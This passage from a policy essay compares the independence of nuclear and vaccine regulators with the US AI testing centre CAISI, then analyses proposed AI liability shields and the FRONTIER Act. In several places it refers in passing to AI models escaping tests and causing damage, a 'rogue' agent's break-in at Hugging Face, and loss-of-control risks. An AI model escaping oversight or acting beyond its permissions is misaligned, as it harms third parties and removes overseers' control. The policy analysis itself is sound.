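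The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC and left its regulatory division largely unchanged. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, called that division "weak and undernourished." The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees. In 1969 it had received $9 million of the $239 million the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 its share had risen to $54 million of $386 million. It had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion.

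The committee wanted the new commission to have its own research office, so it would not have to rely on the reactor developers for safety studies. The regulators' operating budget would more than double, to about $125 million, with $53 million for safety research. The committee also wanted members from both parties, Senate confirmation, and prompt public reports of abnormal events at nuclear plants. The law that created the NRC kept all these features.

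The NRC soon showed that it could impose large costs on the industry. In March 1979 it ordered five plants to shut down after finding an error in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. It is hard to know whether the split made the difference, because the AEC had ordered 21 reactors to shut down in September 1974 so that inspectors could look for cracked pipes. The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident also found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, where many of the same people worked.

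### The 1972 vaccine audit

The Division of Biologics Standards, which licensed vaccines from 1955 to 1972, had no duty to promote the vaccine industry. It still failed to act independently because its leaders were protecting the division itself.

In June 1971 Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine the division. GAO's *Problems Involving The Effectiveness Of Vaccines*, delivered in 1972, found that the medical profession generally did not consider 75 of the 263 licensed products effective. This figure came from the division's own director. Manufacturers were still selling 32 vaccines with such ingredients, and some had side effects. One was supposed to treat eye infections by giving the patient a fever, which could reach 104°F.

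The problem went back to the beginning of vaccine licensing. As Coleman (2017) explains in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, the 1902 law did not let officials refuse a license to a product that didn't work. They therefore applied the law to as few products as they could, to avoid giving worthless medicines the government's approval. In 1962 Congress required drugs to be effective, and the health department's lawyers repeatedly told the division that this covered vaccines too. The division disagreed and said it needed a new law.

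Its director gave another reason in a July 1969 memo. He was "quite reluctant" to ask for the power to remove ineffective products because the request would give people who wanted to merge the division with the FDA a chance to press their case. The division was therefore leaving ineffective products on the market partly to preserve itself. It did refuse to license new ones, and GAO found none that it had licensed after 1962.

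The AEC also avoided a power that might have caused it trouble. In the late 1960s it refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants released into rivers, and it opposed bills that would have let it do so if they didn't hold coal plants to the same rules. The courts agreed that it lacked the authority. The vaccine division had less of an excuse, since its own department's lawyers had told it that the authority existed.

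GAO found worse problems with flu vaccine. Of 221 batches that the division released from 1966 to 1968, 130 were weaker than its standards allowed. The manufacturers' tests had shown that 115 of these were too weak, but the division's laboratory staff had marked 82 of those as satisfactory. In one batch that passed the manufacturer's tests, the division measured the strength of one component at less than 1% of the reference vaccine's. Under the division's instructions, its own tests were meant to check how well manufacturers tested and were not a basis for rejecting a batch.

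The laboratory chief blamed the mouse test used at the time, which was indeed unreliable. But when he retested 55 of the weak batches with a better method, 48 still failed. In July 1968 he had warned the director that it would be "sad" to let companies sell poor flu vaccine for another season. The division had become used to accepting manufacturers' results, and GAO did not find that manufacturers had pressured or paid anyone.

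Ribicoff's questions led to changes before the audit was finished. In November 1971 the health secretary decided that the government already had the power to require effective vaccines, and in February 1972 he formally gave that power to the division's parent, the NIH. The division's director had tried to avoid a merger with the FDA, but the way he did this was part of the reason the secretary moved vaccine licensing there in July 1972. It became the FDA's Bureau of Biologics.

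The FDA asked outside experts to review the older vaccines, which took years. GAO's *Answers to Questions on Selected FDA Bureau of Biologics' Regulation Activities* (1980) found that weak scientific understanding of the products, the difficulty of running good trials and the number of products still held the bureau back. The transfer had given vaccine licensing to people willing to use their authority, but it could not fill the gaps in scientific knowledge.

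### The NRC under pressure

Both reforms lasted for decades. The NRC even survived an early-1980s effort to dismantle it, which Wellock and Boyle (2025) describe in *Atomic Fission*. But a later government can weaken an independent agency without abolishing it.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. He argued that the agency had become so afraid of remote risks that it was stopping the country from building reactors, and that only two of the reactors approved since 1978 had begun commercial operation. He ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months, reconsider its basic assumptions about low doses of radiation, and rewrite its rules in consultation with the White House. The final rules were due in November 2026.

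Part of this had support in both parties. In 2024 large majorities in Congress had passed a law telling the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. But a deadline set by a president who wants more reactors puts the NRC's staff in much the same position as the AEC's staff during the Fermi 1 case. When the government shut down in the fall of 2025, the NRC stopped its normal work. According to a notice on the web page for Wellock and Boyle's history, the agency continued essential safety work and the tasks in Trump's order.

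On June 13, 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, whose term was due to run until 2029. By law, a president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had cited none of these grounds. A White House spokesperson replied that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals, and that the president had the right to remove people who exercise his authority.

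That is a serious argument about democracy, since voters choose the president and not the commissioners. Critics answer that the public needs someone who can reject a popular project when it is unsafe. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that compromising the NRC's independence would make a serious accident more likely. No accident has tested this prediction. A single firing does not show that the NRC has approved anything unsafe, but the remaining commissioners know that they could also be fired.

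The danger is greater when an industry has a liability shield. Without one, state and federal courts can decide whether a company was careful enough, and the president can't fire a judge or jury for finding against the company. When a shield makes an agency's rules the main deterrent, a president who controls the agency also controls most of the deterrence.

### The vaccine advisers

The CDC's vaccine advisory committee only gives advice, but it has a lot of influence because its recommendations guide doctors. CDC recommendations also help determine which vaccines the liability shield covers, since a new vaccine can join the compensation program only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress taxes it.

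On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all seventeen members of the committee. He said it had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that a clean sweep was needed to restore public trust. He also pointed out that the administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticized vaccines.

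Kennedy had some grounds for concern about conflicts. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found omissions on nearly all the financial disclosure forms of the CDC's outside advisers, on every kind of committee. But the problem had shrunk by the time Kennedy acted. In 2025, researchers found that the share of vaccine committee members reporting a conflict had fallen from more than 40% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. Kennedy could have addressed the remaining conflicts by removing the members who had them.

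Doctors' groups and the dismissed members objected that Kennedy had discarded the committee's experience and put the committee under political control. In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending that all newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine. Supporters said parents should have more choice when the mother tests negative for the virus. Critics replied that testing misses some infected mothers and that the vaccine at birth has a long safety record.

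The CDC's leaders had little protection either. In August 2025 the White House fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, about four weeks after she took office. The White House said she was not aligned with the president's goals (Kapoor, 2025, *CDC head fired after 4 weeks leading US public health agency*). Her lawyers said she had refused to "rubber-stamp unscientific, reckless directives" or fire health experts (Michigan Public, 2025). At least four other senior officials resigned that week. Monarez later told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied.

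Kennedy blamed industry for corrupting scientific advice, while his critics blamed politics. Both can corrupt an agency's advice at once. Replacing every adviser on a committee to remove companies' influence leaves the committee dependent on the official who chose the replacements.

### CAISI and the White House

Unlike the NRC and the vaccine regulators, which had decades of independence to lose, CAISI has never had much. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow, and it has no founding law or fixed-term leader.

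In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the removal came after officials realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward the company.

A government could reasonably worry about a director who had recently worked for a company he would be testing, but it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. The center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, though he had left years earlier. Whatever the White House's main reason, the center's staff learned that their director could lose his job because of where he had worked.

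His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent agency, NIST, became acting director and was still doing both jobs as of early November.

Meanwhile, the public was learning less about the center's work. In May, the Commerce Department deleted the web page that described how Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing, according to Quartz (2026). Published assessments stopped in June, and members of Congress began asking why in August. When the Associated Press asked about the center in the fall, the White House did not answer its specific questions, ABC News reported.

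Some of the center's work has still come out, including its July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. There may be good security reasons to withhold other results. But if the government publishes the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones, a clean record for an American model will be weak evidence that it is safe.

The White House has also become more involved in the center's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report in The Information that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department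 showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

Being closer to the president could help the center, which had only a small part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 and can't protect anyone if nobody consults it. Some people quoted by ABC News think the change could bring it more attention and money. Others fear that officials will alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry.

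The main worry about CAISI is that it now works more closely with the White House while publishing less, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials are listening to its findings or suppressing them. Close ties to government do not by themselves compromise a testing body, since UK AISI has them too.

### Which protections worked?

Lawmakers have discussed several ways to make CAISI more independent. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would set its budget, would also write the center into law. The history of the two advisory committees in this section suggests that this would help up to a point. Congress made the AEC's reactor safety committee permanent in 1957, so when Trump wanted to shrink it in 2025, he could only order it cut to the minimum the law required. The surgeon general created the vaccine advisory committee in 1964, and Kennedy could replace all its members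 in a day.

A law that only establishes the center would protect it from abolition and little else. The reactor committee survived but lost its workload. For years, health secretaries ignored their legal duty to report on safer vaccines, and they faced no consequences because nobody in Congress was checking.

Moving the center to another department would probably replace one conflict of interest with another. Lawmakers have considered the Departments of Energy, War and State, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputers, and the War Department uses AI, so both would have their own reasons to want a model approved. The House bill calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, possibly as a separate agency, but still within the Commerce Department.

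A fully separate agency has a better record. After the AEC was split, nuclear regulators had their own budget, research staff and leaders, and did not have to answer to officials who were building reactors. For vaccines, the government instead moved licensing from a research institute to the FDA, a larger agency that already regulated drugs. Both reforms gave the work to an agency whose main job was regulation. An AI agency could get the same benefit inside an existing regulator, as long as that regulator did not also promote AI.

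Fixed terms offer less protection than they used to. They did not prevent Hanson's dismissal, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two other officials with similar protections out of office while their lawsuits continued. Commissions also have drawbacks. After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission that investigated the accident was so unimpressed by the NRC's leadership that it recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Carter kept the five-member NRC but gave its chairman more power. Fixed terms would still be worth having at an AI agency, because a president who wanted to remove a commissioner would have to do it publicly and perhaps defend it in court.

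Public disclosure helped most in both of the older cases. The cooling hearings revealed doubts that the AEC had tried to keep quiet, and the GAO audit revealed the ineffective vaccines. Neither regulator volunteered the information, and their usual overseers did not force it out. The AEC's overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had spent years promoting nuclear power. Ribicoff, who had no such stake, requested the vaccine audit, and three years later he also steered through the Senate committee the bill that split the AEC.

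Disclosure works only if neither the agency nor the president can choose whether it happens. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of every model assessment within, say, sixty days. Officials could leave out details that would help attackers, and GAO could check that they had not also left out embarrassing results. The House bill would instead let a developer block publication of anything it had shared with CAISI.

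## AI liability shields proposed so far

Congress has not given AI developers a liability shield. But since 2025, American lawmakers have introduced at least three bills that would offer one, and a policy researcher who later advised the White House has designed another shield. None of these proposals would require a government agency to decide whether a model is safe before its developer gains protection.

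### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would have protected developers only from claims over "critical harms." A critical harm kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also happen because someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model itself, with no meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

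Under SB 3444's thresholds, a developer could owe less for a larger disaster. Suppose a model acting alone wrecks other companies' computers. If the damage is $900 million, the victims can sue for all of it, but if the damage is $1.1 billion, they may get nothing. After a nuclear accident, by contrast, the industry pays for all damage up to a limit and is protected only above it.

To qualify for protection, a developer had to avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is much harder to prove than negligence. A developer that carelessly skipped an important test would still have been protected.

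The developer also had to publish a safety protocol and, at release, a report. The protocol outlined the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security practices, and the developer had to follow it before releasing the model. The report summarized the test results and what the developer had done about any risks. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from both documents, and could skip both if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in its abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.

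No official would have judged the quality of these documents. The bill listed the topics that a protocol had to cover but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could have chosen a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it, and the protocol would still have met the requirements. The Illinois attorney general's only role was to receive a certificate from any developer that qualified through an agreement with a federal agency. A false certificate would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty.

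That federal agreement was one of two alternative routes for a developer that had already written a similar protocol. The agreement had to let the agency test the developer's models and release information about models already on the market, but a model did not have to pass the tests. CAISI would have been the obvious partner, but its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing results, so they might not have qualified.

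The other way to qualify under the Illinois bill was to agree to be bound by the EU's code of practice. This would have involved a regulator with real powers, the EU AI Office. But the bill required only the agreement, so a developer that later broke the code could have argued that it still qualified.

One clause weakened the bargain further by treating developers as compliant with the Illinois act if they complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. If a court had found California's SB 53 similar enough, developers that already followed it would have gained protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

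If a developer had invoked the shield after a disaster and the victims had disputed it, a judge could have examined the developer's conduct. But the judge would have asked whether the developer followed its own protocol, which the bill required only before release. A developer that stopped monitoring its model a month after release might have kept its protection.

### Who wanted SB 3444?

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. At the April hearing, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that separate state laws are hard for smaller companies to follow. OpenAI made a similar case for consistent rules. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes the company's argument that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm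 while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped lawmakers in two other states write bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

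In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to consistent safety rules and had been "silent" on the shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The text made publishing the two documents only a condition of the shield, so without the shield developers would have had no duty to publish anything.

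Illinois SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate extended its deadline four times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 even though it lacks SB 3444's liability protection, which suggests that lawmakers may not need to offer a shield to get AI companies to accept outside audits.

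### Private certification

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an exchange with much more checking. A developer that volunteers for oversight by a private body would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes this kind of private oversight.

He argues for the protection on the grounds that we don't hold other general-purpose services responsible for their customers' crimes. If a swindler defrauds people by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. An electricity company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. The argument is weaker for AI in one respect, because a model might teach an amateur how to attack a hospital, whereas a phone company doesn't give the swindler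 any skills.

The process would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its safety and security standards. A developer chooses a body, which certifies the developer if it meets the standards.
3. The body audits the developer about once a year. If the developer has stopped complying, the body can withdraw the certificate, and the protection ends.
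4. The commission audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licenses. It can revoke the license of a body that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection.

A developer would also lose its protection in any case where it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of its models, including when a model escapes from a test and harms strangers. OpenAI could not have used this shield to defend itself over the Hugging Face break-in.

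Ball would certify companies rather than models, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a rule written for one kind of model soon goes out of date. Certifying a company also lets auditors examine its research practices and unreleased models. But a developer could release several new models between audits without anyone outside the company examining them.

He gives several reasons for using private bodies. Government agencies are slow, and their budgets depend on politics. A single powerful regulator would also attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens. Lawyers, for example, might press it to require that a lawyer review any legal advice a model gives. Nobody yet knows how to regulate AI well, so it makes sense to let several bodies try different methods.

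Competition among certifiers is also the proposal's main weakness, because developers would choose their own certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The commission is supposed to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win business in the same way. But to recognize a careless audit, its staff would need to know what a careful one would have found. The government would therefore need fewer experts under this proposal, but they would have to be just as skilled.

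The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license if that would expose several large developers to lawsuits at once. Accounting offers a parallel. In 2002 the Justice Department prosecuted Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, and the firm collapsed, leaving only four large accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million and a period of supervision. Licensing many small certifiers would make each one easier to punish but give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

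Ball leaves some terms open. Lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let the victims prove otherwise, or the protection could end. Either version would avoid SB 3444's cliff, since a developer would have less protection as the harm grew.

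California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a similar system into law. The state attorney general would have chosen the private bodies after reviewing their plans for assessing and auditing developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. A private body could have withdrawn a certificate, and the attorney general could have removed a private body that failed to do its job. But the attorney general's office is mostly lawyers, so it would have had to hire or borrow technical experts to judge the plans. The bill did not pass in 2025.

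### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer, engineer or financial adviser, uses an AI tool to serve a client. If a doctor relied on a model that misread a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. NBC News quotes the argument that licensed professionals "are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make."

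The developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the model, what the model does badly, and the main instructions that shape its behavior. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update these documents within 30 days of finding a new one. It would lose the protection if it didn't, or if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. No agency would check the documents, so an injured client would have to persuade a court that they were wrong or late.

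The professionals would do some of the checking. A doctor who has to pay for a model's mistakes has a good reason to read its documentation and stop using it if it seems unreliable. The Vaccine Act relies on doctors in a similar way, but the FDA reviews a vaccine's warnings, whereas the AI developer would write its own warnings. A doctor who used a model on 500 patients might never notice if it misread one scan in a thousand, although the developer might have data from millions of patients.

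The three shields cover very different cases. The table assumes that the developer has met the conditions and was not reckless, and that lawmakers adopt Ball's proposal without a limit on the size of the harm.

| What happens | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to attack a hospital, and one patient dies | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Terrorists use a model to make a weapon that kills 1,000 people | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
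| A model escapes from a test and does $2 billion of damage | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A doctor relies on a model's wrong diagnosis | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

The RISE Act would weaken deterrence of a catastrophe the least, because harm to a professional's client is usually limited and someone with insurance remains liable. SB 3444 would weaken it the most. In two of the cases above, a developer would be deterred only by the small chance that victims could prove recklessness and by the damage to its reputation.

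### What Bessent rejected

On September 15, 2026, Representative Juan Vargas of California asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for." He argued that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers liable for what they build, and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

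The labs had asked instead for relief from antitrust law. In an essay published a few days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked out voluntary standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to write such an exemption into law.

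Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Companies that break it can owe three times the damage they cause, and their executives can go to prison. An exemption would have protected developers from lawsuits over such an agreement, but not from a lawsuit by the family of a patient who died in a cyberattack.

Bessent repeated his refusal on CNBC the following week. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he imagined the labs warning of a 10% chance of an extinction-level event and then asking the government to relieve them of liability. He also said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to." Each of them can, but a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why the companies wanted an agreement. The administration's concern about "moat-digging" is reasonable too, since the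 largest companies could use a safety agreement to keep out smaller rivals.

Bessent may have had earlier requests in mind. OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, although it disavowed the shield in May. The law professor Zephyr Teachout says in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies also wanted Congress to override state AI laws. A broadly worded override could also end some tort claims. But there is little sign that the labs were asking in September for protection from lawsuits by people their models might hurt. Bessent's answer still matters for any future bargain because it commits a senior official to opposing that kind of protection.

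### Proposals to strengthen liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, whereas SB 3444 would have ended most of their liability. Victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses the same thresholds as SB 3444, 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, and adds serious injury to 500 people and major disruption of critical infrastructure.

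The institute compares frontier AI to blasting or storing explosives, which can hurt people even when a company is careful. It also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the developer keeps the evidence out of their reach. Its bill would void contracts that make a developer's customers pay for catastrophes. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions of the model. It could not defend itself by claiming that the model had acted on its own.

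How much strict liability would add depends on how often victims can prove carelessness. In the earlier worked example, a $300 million precaution would halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Under negligence law, a rich developer that skips the precaution faces an expected bill of $1 billion, multiplied by the victims' chance of proving their case. A developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, even if the disaster happens. Negligence law therefore gives the developer enough financial reason to take the precaution as long as victims have at least a 30% chance of success. If the institute is right that carelessness is nearly impossible to prove, strict liability would make a big difference.

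Strict liability can even deter a developer less than negligence law does if the developer could not pay in full. Suppose a developer with $40 billion is considering a $300 million precaution. If victims could always prove carelessness, skipping the precaution would cost the developer an expected $400 million under negligence law, so it would take the precaution. Under strict liability, it would have to pay after a disaster even if it had been careful. The precaution would therefore save it only an expected $200 million, so the developer would skip it. But strict liability would get some money to more victims, and it would make a developer consider risks that no court would think to ask about, including the risk of releasing the model at all.

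Other proposals would make more modest changes. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters because an escaped agent's victims, such as Hugging Face, may never have been the developer's customers. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. That would settle whether software is a product, which courts have argued about for decades.

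In September 2026 Hawley also announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is the standard that SB 3444's critics thought too low. Hawley's bill would help victims if it added to existing claims, but it would be a partial shield if it replaced negligence claims. At a Senate hearing that week, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) covers the bill and the hearing.

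### Liability or regulation first?

Some of the strongest supporters of liability don't want a regulator. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Sacks called a new AI agency a "DMV for AI," after the state motor vehicle offices known for long lines. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China, without such constraints, moved ahead (Fortune, 2026). He is only partly right about China, where many public AI services already have to wait for officials to accept their registration.

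The Future of Life Institute would keep agencies' existing powers and add strict liability. A supporter can point out that American regulators are weak today and that lawsuits do not depend on them. Courts already exist, can make a company hand over its emails, and do not lose their funding for displeasing the president. Ohm argued that judges have adapted old liability principles to new technology for centuries.

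Adapting those principles takes time, however. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents address who should pay for the damage a rogue agent does, or how careful a developer has to be. It is also unclear how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user who instructed the agent. A developer deciding today how much to spend on safety can only guess how a court will rule in 2030.

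People who would put regulation first point to disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Insurers may not want to cover even much smaller ones. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. In Bessent's own example, human extinction caused by AI, nobody would be left to sue. A government that can block a model can act before anyone is hurt. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

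Weil has proposed a way for lawsuits to deter disasters too big for developers to pay for. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. If an accident that did $5 million of damage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. Developers would then pay for dangerous behavior while they still have the money. But someone would have to estimate the chance of disaster. The punitive damages in this example would also be twenty times the compensation, and the Supreme Court usually objects when they are ten or more times the compensation.

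Ball argues that private certifiers could start sooner than a federal agency and keep up with the technology better. He may be right about speed, but his plan needs a shield to attract developers, so its success depends on how much they fear lawsuits. Many developers will sign up if courts are strict about misuse, but they will have little reason to if courts are lenient. This is a reason to let liability develop first, even for people who eventually want to replace some of it.

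The main drawback of waiting to enact a shield is that victims and developers would face unclear law for several years. Acting early would remove the threat of lawsuits before anyone knew whether its replacement worked, which is the main problem with that approach. Ball's plan offers some protection against this problem because developers would lose their shield if the certifier failed. SB 3444 offered almost none. Its shield would have ended if the federal government imposed overlapping requirements, giving developers a reason to oppose federal rules.

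The administration may now be weakening regulatory liability, which deters carelessness alongside private lawsuits. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This could lead companies to report more incidents, but deterrence would then depend more on private lawsuits, which is another reason not to restrict them yet.

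## Bills that would create a regulator

Congress could also create a regulator first and leave liability law mostly alone. The main bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would put a new federal official in charge of frontier AI, but private organizations would do most of the inspections.

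### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. It sorts developers into three groups by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to the government |
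| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Register, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire an IVO to assess whether its precautions are good enough |

The bill would require only the richest developers to get an outside judgment on whether their precautions are adequate. Shavell's theory suggests giving priority to poorer developers, because lawsuits give them very little reason to be careful compared with rich ones. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold without publishing a framework or hiring an auditor. The sponsors can answer that very large companies make the most capable models today, and that the bill's emergency powers apply to developers of any size.

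The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which will be a problem if training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 2 × 10^25 in two years, and the Act would no longer cover it.

### The under secretary

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days, and it could remove the under secretary just as quickly.

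The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the kinds of changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule because they have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. If the framework rules were late, developers would still have to publish frameworks a year after the Act became law, but they would have no federal minimum to meet. A delay in the IVO rules would also delay the assessments.

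The bill does not authorize any money for this work. It lets the under secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could fund the office through a separate spending law, but CAISI's budget suggests that Congress may not provide enough.

### One model's path through the bill

Suppose the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027, and applies to a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales. The rules are due by August 28, 2027, and the developer's framework by March 1, 2028. The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the under secretary first licenses one that has room for clients, so it would never begin if no IVO qualified. If the under secretary grants that license on December 1, 2027, the developer has until December 1, 2028, to hire an IVO, which then has up to six months to deliver its first report. The government might wait until June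 2029, twenty-seven months after the bill became law, for the first assessment.

Once the system is running, a developer building a new model would not need permission at any of these steps, though a reactor or vaccine would need it at each one.

| Step | What the developer must do | Permission a reactor or vaccine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Keep its registration up to date | A construction permit for the reactor |
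| Use the model inside the company | Summarize the risks for the government, normally every three months | An FDA review before the first experimental dose |
| Release the model | Publish a report no later than the release | An operating license or a vaccine license |
| Add a major feature | Publish another report | Approval of major changes to the reactor or the vaccine's production |
| Keep selling it | Give an IVO access, with reports at least twice a year | FDA release of each batch, for many vaccines |

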